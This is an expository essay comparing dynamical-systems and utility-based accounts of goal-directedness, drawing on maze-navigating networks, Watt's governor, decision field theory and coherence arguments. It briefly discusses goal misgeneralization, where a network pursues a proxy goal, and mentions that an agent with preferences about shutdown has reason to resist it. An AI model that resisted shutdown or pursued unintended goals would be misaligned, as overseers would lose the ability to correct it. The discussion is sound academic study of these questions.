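# Dynamical and decision-theoretic accounts of goal-directedness in trained AI systems

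## Two ways to describe a system that reaches an outcome

Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to bring about a particular outcome across varied circumstances. The definition doesn't specify a cause, so it covers both a commuter and a thermostat. Researchers describe such systems in two vocabularies. Decision theory, which philosophers and economists developed to study choice, describes an agent that ranks outcomes and picks the action with the best prospects. Dynamical systems theory, a branch of mathematics with roots in physics, describes a state that changes by a rule and ends up in the same place from many starting points. People now apply both to trained AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, and disagree about which one fits.

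*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) includes a small example that illustrates both descriptions. The researchers trained a neural network to steer a cartoon mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they later put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner.

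One way to describe this is that the network wants the mouse in the corner, prefers the corner to the cheese, and at each fork picks the move that leads there. Langosco and colleagues express this as a difference between the reward the designers used, R, and the reward the network behaves as if it were optimizing, R′.

The other way describes the mouse's behavior without referring to what it wants. The network has no memory. It takes in a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each move, so in any given maze these probabilities depend only on the mouse's current square. We can draw an arrow in each open square to show the most likely move there. If the arrows from every square lead to the corner, a mouse that follows them settles there, much as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl.

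Both descriptions cover the same squares and moves. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats talk of goals and beliefs as a perspective an observer may take, rather than a property the system has or lacks.

The arrows simplify the real behavior. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network from the same project that was trained with the cheese at varying positions within a 5×5 region in the corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge, and it went to the cheese in 71.4% of them. The definitions below use a maze where the mouse ends in the corner.

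### States, attractors and basins

A dynamical system consists of a state, which is everything about the system that affects what it does next, and a rule that turns the current state into the next one. The state space is the set of all possible states, each represented as a point. For the mouse in one maze, it is the set of open squares. A trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from a given starting state, which for the mouse is a route through the maze.

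The remaining terms are easiest to see on a line. Moehlis (2001), in *Bifurcations*, a university tutorial, uses the equation

dx/dt = λ − x²

where the state x is a single number and λ is a parameter, a number that stays put while the system runs. Set λ = 1. At x = 1 and at x = −1 the right-hand side is zero, so a system that starts at either value stays there. Both are fixed points.

The points 1 and −1 respond differently to small disturbances. If x moves from 1 to 1.1, its rate of change becomes 1 − 1.21 = −0.21, so it falls back. If x moves to 0.9, the rate is +0.19, so it climbs back. The point 1 is stable because small disturbances die out. Near −1 they grow, so x climbs to 1 if it starts at −0.9 and falls without limit if it starts at −1.1.

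The point x = 1 is therefore an attractor, a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then do not leave. Its basin of attraction, all the starting states from which the system ends up there, is every number above −1. As λ decreases, the two fixed points, at ±√λ, move toward each other, meet when λ reaches 0, and then vanish. When λ is below 0, the state falls without limit from every starting point. This change is a bifurcation, a qualitative change in long-run behavior when a parameter passes a critical value.

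In the maze, the corner is the attractor, and its basin is the set of squares from which the arrows lead to it. To test stability, someone could move the mouse a few squares off its route and see whether it still reaches the corner. The position of the cheese can serve as λ. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helps predict which way their network goes. If moving the cheese closer switches the route at some distance, that distance is a bifurcation point.

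An attractor can contain more than one state. A mouse that moved back and forth forever between two neighboring squares, and returned to them after a push, would be in an attractor of two states. The definition is contentious beyond such simple cases, and Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, compared several from the literature and noted that mathematicians did not agree on which was most useful. The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) define the basin exactly. A starting state belongs to the basin of a set A if, for every neighborhood of A, however small, the trajectory eventually enters it and stays there. This definition assumes that the trajectory can run for as long as necessary, but some processes in a trained network stop after a few dozen steps.

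### Outcomes, preferences and utility

The decision vocabulary starts from outcomes, the ways an episode can end. For the mouse, these are reaching the corner, reaching the cheese, or running out of time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measure preference among outcomes by counting how often each occurs. They put a trained agent in 8×8 mazes that each hold two objects, such as a red cross and a blue ring. For each pair of objects, they run 100 episodes and record how often the agent reaches each object first and how often it reaches neither within 200 steps. By this measure, an agent that reached the cross first in 80 episodes and the ring first in 15 would prefer the cross.

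According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices, while a tradition in economics identifies it with the choices themselves. We can count a neural network's choices, but whether anything inside it should be called a judgment is a further question.

A utility function is a number for each outcome that represents how strongly an agent prefers it. A bare ranking carries no information about strength, so decision theorists get at strength with lotteries. The encyclopedia's example has three holidays: Amsterdam is the worst, Cardiff the best and Bangkok in between. Give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. Suppose a traveler is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The lottery's expected utility, its probability-weighted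 average, is

3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4

so Bangkok has utility 3/4 too. The scale is arbitrary. With 1 and 5 at the ends, Bangkok would get 4. The choices that follow don't depend on the scale, though. Offer the same traveler a lottery with only a 60% chance of Cardiff, worth 0.6 on the first scale, and an expected-utility maximizer, an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility, will take Bangkok. (Such numbers exist only for preferences that obey certain axioms.)

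Utility is easy to confuse with reward. Reward is a score that the designers' program assigns during training, while utility is part of a description of the choices the finished system makes. The designers of the maze rewarded reaching the cheese, but the utility function that fits the mouse's later behavior ranks the corner above the cheese.

One term belongs to both vocabularies. A policy is the rule, learned or designed, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model walk across a grid one square at a time, and they write its policy as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. The grid has its own rule T(s′ | s, a) for where each action leads. Put the two together and the actions drop out:

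P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a)

A fixed policy and a fixed environment together give a rule from states to states, so an agent that follows such a policy in such an environment is always a dynamical system too. The converse is much less clear, because nothing in this equation guarantees that a simple utility function would describe the policy well.

### Training, inference and three time scales

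Training produced the arrows in the maze. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Mini and colleagues' maze network has about 3.5 million of them, and large language models have billions. Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs the network on some examples, scores the output with a loss (a number that is low when the output is good), and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this, often millions of times.

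Maze networks learn by reinforcement learning. The network tries moves without being shown the correct ones, and training raises the probability of the moves that led to more reward. Brown and Young give +1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step, which favors short routes.

Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a language model learns to predict the next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In the next stage, post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses.

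Inference means running the trained network with its weights fixed. A language model takes the text so far as input, computes a probability for every possible next token, samples one, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, separates three dynamical systems in all this and calls them clocks.

| Process | State | One step | Why "attractor" is only approximate |
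| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | All the weights | One update of the weights | The data and the step size change along the way, and random sampling of examples adds noise |
| Forward pass | The activations: a list of numbers for each token | One layer of the network | Each layer applies its own rule, and the run ends after 6 to about 100 layers |
| Generation | The whole text so far | One more token | The text only gets longer, so no state ever comes back |

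The simplest training step is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. In the forward pass, each layer adds an update to its input: xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ). Generation appends a randomly drawn token y to the text s, so sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, y).

Training, text generation and the pass through the layers are nested processes, since every training step and every new token takes a full pass through the layers. An attractor is a set of states, and each process has a different kind of state. When training settles at a low loss, the weights have settled. Those weights fix a rule for producing text, and under that rule conversations may tend toward one ending, several, or none. Conversely, a model that prints the same sentence over and over is stuck in generation, while its weights stay as training left them. Even then,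 only the recent tokens recur, since the full text keeps growing. A report that a model "converges on" something could refer to any of the three processes, and evidence of convergence in one is not automatically evidence of convergence in another.

The separation has exceptions. Farid notes that when developers train a model on text that models wrote, generation starts to drive training.

The mouse's corner is most similar to an attractor of generation, except that each step is a move instead of a token. The state is the mouse's position in the maze, which is outside the network.

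### What "better" can mean

The question is which description is better for which system, and over which of these time scales. One description may be better than another at predicting behavior, explaining the mechanism that produces it, or guiding someone who wants to change it. A description that is good for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn prediction into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, by a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by the function it optimizes. Each family of descriptions assigns some average probability to the moves that the system actually made: M_d for devices, M_g for agents. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

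P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Their informal examples follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor description of a falling stone because it doesn't explain the parabolic path, which Newton's laws predict directly. For a thermostat, the goal and device descriptions work about equally well. For the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the device description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" fits in a line. The AlphaGo comparison is a little unfair to dynamics, because an attractor can summarize a complicated rule about as briefly as a goal can. The choice is therefore usually between two short summaries.

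Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such measurements reveal anything objective about a system. A mouse that runs through a maze to the cheese might want that piece, any piece, or just an end to its hunger, and the same run fits all three. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. That is a real problem for anyone who asks whether a network truly has a goal, but less of a problem for a comparison of predictions, which is already about fit.

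A description can predict what a system does without explaining how the system does it. A utility function that ranks the corner above the cheese may predict every turn and still leave open whether the network represents either of them. The same is true of the arrows on the floor. To find out, Mini and colleagues had to look inside the network. About halfway through it, they found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity tracks where the cheese is.

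They then used this to intervene by setting a single activation, out of 32,768 at that point in the network, to a large positive value, and the mouse often headed for the matching spot in the maze. They could not have worked out which activation to change from either "it wants the corner" or "it settles in the corner". The two descriptions do affect what people investigate first. Someone who thinks in utilities will look at the reward and at which mazes the network trained on, while someone who thinks in attractors will ask how hard a push it takes to get the mouse out of the basin.

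## The dispute in cognitive science over computation and dynamics

In the 1990s, cognitive scientists argued over a similar pair of descriptions of people and animals. The orthodox view was that a mind is a kind of digital computer, which holds symbols for things in the world and follows rules to turn them into other symbols. The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) that a mind is instead a dynamical system, and that thinking is movement through a state space. The paper's main example is a part from a steam engine.

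### Two ways to govern a steam engine

A factory's steam engine has to turn at a steady speed while the load on it changes and the fire burns hotter or cooler. One solution is a small computer. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, quotes van Gelder's imaginary design, which amounts to this loop:

1. Measure the flywheel's speed.
2. Compare it with the target. If they match, go back to step 1.
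3. Otherwise, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate the valve adjustment that would change it that much.
4. Adjust the valve and go back to step 1.

James Watt's centrifugal governor, from the late eighteenth century, has no such steps. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and upward, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. The arms obey the equation

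d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where θ is the arms' angle from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n is the gear ratio (so nω is the spindle's speed), g is gravity, l is the arms' length and r is the friction at the hinges. The first term is the outward throw of the spin, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third slows any motion.

At a given speed, the arms come to rest where their velocity and acceleration are both zero, which gives cos θ = g / (l n²ω²). Half-meter arms rest at about 60° when the spindle turns once a second, and at about 66° when it turns 1.1 times a second. Below roughly 0.7 turns a second they hang straight down, which makes that speed a bifurcation point.

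In a working engine ω varies, because the arms move the valve, which changes ω. A second equation describes how the engine's speed responds to the valve, and the two equations have to be solved together. With enough friction, the combined system settles at a steady speed.

That steady speed varies slightly with the load. A heavier load requires a wider valve opening, and the valve opens wider only if the arms drop, which happens when the engine runs slightly slower. The equations predict this small error, while "It wants to run at 50 turns a minute" is a good summary of the governor but leaves the error out.

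### Van Gelder's argument

The argument of the 1995 paper runs roughly as follows.

1. Many people accept the computational view partly because they can't think what else a mind could be.
2. Holding an engine's speed steady looks like a job for measurement and calculation.
3. The centrifugal governor does this job with no symbols, no calculations and no separate steps.
4. So a system can perform a task that looks like calculation without calculating anything.
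5. Minds resemble the governor in relevant ways: they work in real time, and brain, body and surroundings all keep affecting one another.
6. So minds may well be dynamical systems, and the computational view has a live competitor.

The fifth step is the weak one, and the governor does little to support it. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, objects that the governor can't play the role for the dynamical view that the Turing machine plays for the computational one. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with an exact definition, so mathematicians can prove which other machines are equivalent to it. The governor is a single physical device, and nobody has defined what it takes to be "relevantly similar" to it. Eliasmith adds that connectionists, who were already modeling the mind with neural networks, already knew the lessons van Gelder drew from the governor.

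Van Gelder's 1998 restatement partly meets this objection by replacing the resemblance to a governor with a definition. A system is dynamical to the extent that distances between its states affect its behavior. The governor qualifies because the valve closes a little more when the arms are a little higher. Van Gelder also separates the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems from the claim that scientists can and should understand them as such. In support, he cites the success of dynamics in other sciences, the importance of timing in thought and action, and the fact that brains organize themselves.

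The definition also answers the complaint that the thesis is trivial because every computer is a dynamical system. In a Turing machine, the next step depends on which symbol a square of the tape holds, not on how "far" that symbol is from any other. Van Gelder points out that we could label the machine's successive moments with names from the New York telephone directory instead of numbers. The voltages in a computer's circuits do obey differential equations, but the thesis concerns the highest level that explains the performance. For a computer that calculates someone's taxes, that level is the program. The thesis is false of the tax program, so van Gelder's claim that it's true of people isn't trivial.

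### Whether the arm angle represents the speed

Step 3 depends on the governor having no representations, and this claim was the most contested part of the argument. Van Gelder held that representation, computation, step-by-step operation and division into parts with separate small jobs usually occur together.

Van Gelder begins by pointing out that engineers explain Watt's governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel replies that it doesn't matter whether they use the word. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added arms to turn the speed into something that can, and anyone explaining the device to a puzzled newcomer will start there. Van Gelder also says that a correlation between the arms' angle and the flywheel's speed wouldn't amount to representation. Bechtel agrees, and adds that a representation also needs a user, meaning another part that relies on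 the state to do its own job, which in the governor is the valve.

Van Gelder then denies that there is a proper correlation. After the speed changes, the arms take a moment to catch up, and they move the valve even while they lag. Bechtel regards this as only brief misrepresentation, which any account of representation has to allow. Van Gelder considered his deepest reason to be that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle to describe as one standing for the other. Bechtel sees no conflict, because a thing can stand in for something it also affects.

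Bechtel has the better argument in this exchange, but it relies on a very broad notion of representation. By this standard even yeast has representations, since the level of one molecule (ADP) carries information about whether the cell needs more energy, and fermentation speeds up or stops accordingly. The psychologist Tonneau discusses the worry that such a loose definition makes everything a representation. Still, in the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a longtime defender of the governor argument admits that Bechtel may have changed her mind on one point.

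The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio (1994) pointed to a different difficulty. The governor is always in contact with the speed it regulates. Someone who plans next month's trip, or wonders what would have happened if they had taken the other job, is thinking about things that aren't there. Clark and Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry" because something inside the system has to stand in for what is absent.

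Van Gelder answers that dynamical systems can have representations too, in the form of attractors, trajectories or parameter settings. Eliasmith calls this self-defeating, because if an attractor can be a representation, so can an arm angle. Even if dynamical systems have representations, they still differ from computers. In a passage that Bechtel quotes, van Gelder and Robert Port say that a computer's rules operate on its representations, while a dynamical system's rules operate on numbers, whether or not those numbers represent anything. Some philosophers still deny that thinking about absent things requires representation. Even if they are wrong, the objection applies only to the claim that minds have no representations, which a dynamicist can drop while keeping the rest of the account.

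### Decisions that take time

Van Gelder also criticized utility theory for taking an agent's utilities as given, without explaining the motives behind them or why they change. He argued that it leaves out deliberation, including how the agent wavers, how long this lasts, and how its length affects the choice.

One alternative was the motivational oscillatory theory of the psychologists James Townsend and Jerome Busemeyer. It concerns an agent and a single desirable object, such as food. Differential equations connect its four parts, which Eliasmith lists as motivation, consumption, preference, and action, which depends on the distance to the object. As the agent gets hungry, its preference for food rises, so it approaches and eats. Eating reduces hunger, the preference falls, and the agent stops until hunger builds up again. If small disturbances to this cycle die out, the whole cycle is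 an attractor.

A utility theorist can let the utility of food depend on hunger, which makes it consistent to eat at noon and refuse food at one. But this requires a rule for how hunger changes, which the oscillatory model adds. Eliasmith's criticism is harder to answer. Van Gelder presented the model as evidence about high-level decisions, but it only covers when to eat. Busemeyer and Townsend also described their own modeling as computational, which makes it an odd example of an alternative to computation.

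Decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993, is a better example. It covers choices whose results are uncertain. While a person deliberates, their attention moves among the possible gains and losses, and each option's momentary appeal, its valence, rises and falls. Preference adds up these valences over time, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold. For two options, A and B, a simple version is

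Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − s)Pₜ + Vₜ₊₁

where P is the preference for A over B, V is the momentary difference in valence and s is the rate at which earlier impressions fade. V varies randomly around an average d, the difference between the two options' expected utilities, with standard deviation σ. The person picks A when P reaches k and B when it reaches −k.

Suppose nothing fades (s = 0), A is slightly better (d = 0.1) and σ = 1. If the steps are small and P starts at zero, the chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^(−2dk/σ²)). The last column of the table is for someone who starts out leaning toward B, perhaps out of habit.

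| Threshold k | Average deliberation time, P starts at 0 | Chance of A, P starts at 0 | Chance of A, P starts at −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 60% | 33% |
| 5 | 23 | 73% | 64% |
| 10 | 76 | 88% | 85% |

The utilities are the same in every row. A person in a hurry uses a low threshold, and if they lean toward B, they pick B two times out of three. With more time, the same person usually picks A. Someone who inferred a fixed utility function from the hurried choices would get the order of the options wrong. Close decisions also take longer. With d = 0.01 and a threshold of 10, the average time rises from 76 to about 100. Busemeyer and Townsend used the theory to explain both the reversals under time pressure and the slowness of close decisions, which a static utility function leaves out.

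But the theory still contains utilities. They set d, and as the threshold rises, the chance of picking the better option approaches 1. If memory doesn't fade, the model approaches an expected-utility maximizer as the threshold grows without limit. The dynamics add nothing if we only want to predict which option a patient chooser, meaning one with a high threshold, ends up with.

### Two fingers and one equation

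The strongest success of the dynamical approach concerns rhythmic finger movement, not deliberation. The psychologist Scott Kelso asked people to wag both index fingers in time. At low speeds, people can do this in phase, with the fingers moving like mirror images, or in antiphase, with both moving left and right together like windshield wipers. As the pace increases, people who start in antiphase switch involuntarily to the in-phase pattern. If they then slow down, they don't switch back at the pace where the first switch happened.

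Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz (1985) described all this with one variable, the relative phase φ, which is 0° in phase and 180° in antiphase:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Both patterns are fixed points at every speed, because both sines are zero there, but antiphase is stable only at lower speeds. Near 180°, a small deviation grows at the rate a − 4b, so it dies out when b/a is above 1/4 and grows when b/a is below 1/4. Near 0°, the rate is −(a + 4b), which is always negative. When the ratio falls to 1/4, the antiphase attractor disappears and only the in-phase one is left. Antiphase becomes stable again when the fingers slow down, but fingers that are already in phase stay there because that pattern is still stable.

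The equation also predicts that people will recover more slowly from a nudge when they are close to the switch. With a = 1, deviations from antiphase die out at a rate of 3 when b = 1 but only 0.2 when b = 0.3, so recovery should take about fifteen times as long. People's movements should also become more erratic before they switch. Kelso and colleagues later found both effects. It is also true that people prefer to move their fingers in phase at high speeds, but knowing this wouldn't lead us to expect either effect.

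Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Michael Turvey (1990) found the same switch in pairs of people who each swung a leg while watching the other. Separate nervous systems controlled the two legs, and only vision linked them, so the pattern doesn't depend on any particular wiring.

### Description without a mechanism

Some philosophers object to that independence from wiring. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism responsible. Otherwise it just redescribes the phenomenon. The finger equation is one of their test cases. Relative phase isn't a muscle or a brain region, and the equation doesn't specify which nerves to examine. Bechtel had already made a similar point about decision field theory, whose variables describe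 features of a choice rather than parts of the chooser.

Van Gelder replied to this kind of objection in 1998 that Newton's account of the planets is also dynamical, and nobody calls it mere description. A bad dynamical model may only fit a curve to the data, but that is a fault of the particular model. This reply is fair but incomplete. The finger equation predicts what would happen at untested speeds, which a redescription of the data can't do. But successful prediction isn't enough to show that the equation explains the movement, since a falling barometer also predicts a storm without explaining it.

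Ross (2014) gives a better reply in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*. Some models show which details make no difference, and so explain why systems with different parts behave alike. A list of one system's parts can't explain that similarity. The coordination of fingers and of legs looks like such a case, though someone treating a patient with poor coordination would still need to know about the nerves.

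Most of the later positions are compromises. Zednik (2011) finds that some dynamical explanations describe mechanisms and others describe laws. Kaplan, in *Moving parts*, treats dynamics as a way to describe how a mechanism's activities unfold over time. Bechtel considers the two approaches complementary and notes that an accurate description of what a system does keeps researchers from wasting years explaining something it doesn't do.

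### Where the dispute stands

Neither side won outright. In *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, Mitchell (1998) predicted that a full account of cognition would need both computational and dynamical ideas, and argued that the real problem was to understand how information-processing structures arise in dynamical systems. Later studies of small simulated agents do this in detail.

Phattanasri, Hillel Chiel and Randall Beer (2007) used artificial evolution to produce agents with as few as three neurons. Each agent smelled a cue and then had to open its mouth for edible food or keep it shut for inedible food. The meaning of the smells sometimes reversed without warning, so the agent had to learn from the result of its last bite. The researchers held the inputs constant to find the network's attractors, then followed its state as the inputs changed. Just after each smell or reward,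 the state fell into one of a few separate clusters. The dynamics kept these clusters apart, so treating each one as a single state gave a finite-state machine, a simple kind of digital computer, that accurately summarized how the agent solved the task.

Beer and Paul Williams (2015) evolved agents that watched one object fall and then had to catch or avoid a second one, depending on which was larger. The first object was gone by the time the agents had to choose, which makes the task a small version of Clark and Toribio's problem. Their dynamical analysis showed a bifurcation. Early in the second object's fall, all trajectories headed toward one attractor, but later there were two, one for catching and one for avoiding. Beer and Williams also measured how much each neuron's activity revealed about the objects' sizes. One neuron revealed the most about relative size at about the time the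 two groups of trajectories were furthest apart. These agents are therefore dynamical systems that also store information about an absent object.

Both studies use a technique that already appears in the governor's equation, where we treat ω as a fixed parameter while we work out where the arms will settle, and then let it vary. Hybrid models like these describe fast changes while holding the background fixed, and the modeler chooses where to separate the two. Describing a system with smooth equations therefore doesn't show that it has no separable steps or parts.

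### What carries over to trained networks

Van Gelder restricted the thesis to natural agents and took no position on artificial ones, but the test about distances is easy to apply to them. Training passes the test, since the weights are numbers and a steeper slope in the loss produces a bigger step. The computation through the layers also passes. Text generation is a mixed case. The model uses continuous quantities to choose each token, but token number 500 is no closer in meaning to 501 than to 9,000, and developers could renumber the whole vocabulary without changing the model's behavior. At the level of the text, a language model therefore looks more like van Gelder's digital computer.

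The argument from real time mostly does not apply to trained AI systems. A language model computes the same probabilities whether the chip takes a millisecond or a minute for each layer. Timing does matter when a network steers a robot, because the world changes while the network computes. The argument from coupling applies better, since each move of the maze-running mouse changes what its network receives next.

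The governor holds a speed across varied loads, so it is goal-directed in the sense used here, but nothing in it compares outcomes. A network might also reach one outcome reliably without comparing it to others, so we can't tell from the outcome alone whether the network makes such comparisons.

The old objections are easier to test on a trained network, though, because we can inspect its internals. Bechtel counts a state as a representation if it carries information about something and another part of the system uses it. The cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues found, and used to redirect the mouse, meet both conditions. Kaplan and Craver's demand for a mechanism is also easier to meet when every weight is available, and researchers can compute the fixed points of some networks directly.

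Decision field theory also suggests an experiment. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they choose, so an experimenter can shorten or extend their deliberation. If a model's preferences reverse when it has less room to reason, no single fixed utility function will fit both sets of choices.

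## Goals as utility functions

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the exact conditions under which an agent's preferences between lotteries fit a utility function. The modern version has four axioms. In these axioms, pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
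- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then for some probability p it is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, then it also prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C, whatever C is and for any p above zero.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the expected value of u is higher. This saves a lot of writing. There are infinitely many lotteries over five holidays, and five numbers settle every choice among them. (Researchers now fit such numbers to language models' answers.)

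The theorem applies to an agent's preferences regardless of the mechanism that produces them. An agent could calculate expected utilities, look up each answer in a table or follow habits that happen to satisfy the axioms, and the same u would represent its preferences in every case. The mathematician constructs u from those preferences. "Maximize expected utility" is therefore odd advice, because an agent that satisfies the axioms already does so, and an agent that violates them has no u to maximize.

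The theorem also leaves open whether any agent obeys the axioms, or should. The usual argument that it should is the money pump.

### A money pump with three contracts

*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book that defends each of the axioms, opens with an example set in 1955, in which a dean has three contracts for a candidate. Contract A is a full professorship with a salary of $5,000, contract B is a lower rank at $5,500, and contract C is a lower rank still at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because each step up in rank is worth more to them than $500. But they prefer C to A because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. These preferences are cyclic, so they violate transitivity.

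Suppose the candidate will pay $25 for any swap they prefer. They start with A and pay $25 to swap it for C. Then they pay $25 to swap C for B, and another $25 to swap B for A. They now hold A again but have $75 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

This works on a candidate who considers each offer separately. Suppose instead that the candidate knows there will be at most three offers and that refusing one ends the sequence. They foresee that they would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave them with A, which they like less than C. They will therefore pay for C and refuse the second offer, ending up with $25 less and a contract they prefer to the original. To pump a candidate with foresight, the dean needs a cleverer sequence of offers.

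### Preferences with gaps

People often cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and others like it, as proof that an agent without a utility function must sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one certain to leave it worse off than another available strategy. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that none of the cited theorems has this conclusion. The premises of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem are the axioms, its conclusion is that a utility function exists, and dominated strategies appear in neither. Money pump arguments do involve dominated strategies, but they are separate from the theorems and have their own premises.

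Thornley regards completeness as the axiom most open to doubt. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on the other side of the dispute, gives an example of incomplete preferences. An agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No utility function represents this agent, because anchovy would need to have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, which would make those two equal.

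Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but has no preference against swapping pepperoni for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. It could make both swaps and end up with a pizza it likes less than the one it gave up. Thornley suggests a rule that prevents this: the agent never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up pepperoni will then keep the anchovy. To follow the rule, it only needs to remember its earlier options.

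*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops this into a formal choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, for an agent that compares whole plans. The rule is meant to ensure that the agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The article distinguishes this from a weaker standard, that the agent's preferences never force it into a sure loss. The pizza agent meets the weaker standard without any rule, because nothing compels it to swap.

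One way to defend completeness is to construct a money pump against agents with preferential gaps, as *Money-Pump Arguments* does for violations of every axiom. The argument has to exclude Thornley's rule, most naturally by assuming that options an agent can no longer have shouldn't affect what it chooses now. But an agent that avoids losses by remembering what it gave up seems to have little reason to accept that premise.

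In reply, *Why Not Subagents?* models the pizza agent as a committee of two subagents, each with a utility function and a veto. The first ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, and the second ranks anchovy over pepperoni over mushroom. Suppose a coin flip will bring either a mushroom pizza with an offer to swap it for anchovy, or an anchovy pizza with an offer to swap it for pepperoni. The first subagent would veto the swap to anchovy and the second would veto the swap to pepperoni, so the committee would end up with mushroom or anchovy. If they agree in advance to allow both swaps, it gets anchovy or pepperoni at the same odds, which both like better because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Under this contract, the agent behaves as if it ranked pepperoni over anchovy and anchovy over mushroom, so its preferences no longer have a gap.

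This shows how gaps could close, but only for subagents that foresee the offers and can bind themselves. An agent that compares whole plans could also accept both swaps in this case and still have no preference about anchovy in the next one. Some defenders add that for any capable agent with gaps, one could build an equally capable and often simpler agent without them. That may well be true, but it is a claim about which agents are likely to exist, and the theorems don't establish it. Some researchers would like to build the gaps in, because an agent with no preference about when it shuts down has less reason to resist being shut down.

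So Thornley is right about the theorems. Money pumps still give an agent a reason to avoid circular preferences, but a much weaker reason to have preferences that cover every pair of options.

### Every behavior maximizes something

Another problem, raised by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, is that a utility function is too easy to find. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* condenses his argument to two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. A system can therefore maximize a utility function without being goal-directed.

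The first premise has a short proof. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Under the utility function U, the system's actual behavior earns 1 at every step, the most any behavior can earn per step. If deviating could prolong the episode and earn more in total, we can set U to zero permanently after the first deviation. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which perfectly maximizes the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches.

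The choices of the candidate in the dean's office can be made consistent in the same way. If outcomes are whole histories, "contract A" and "contract A after three swaps and $75 in fees" are different outcomes, and the candidate may prefer the second. Their choices are then no longer circular, because no outcome comes up twice.

Shah's construction is valid but useless for prediction. The function U only restates the system's policy, assigning 1 to behavior that follows the policy and 0 to any other behavior, so we would need to know every move in advance to write it down. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but says it misses a connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts also looks for such a connection, in a pressure on agents to become coherent. Neither reply makes the bare statement "it maximizes some utility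 function" informative; to do that, we have to exclude some utility functions.

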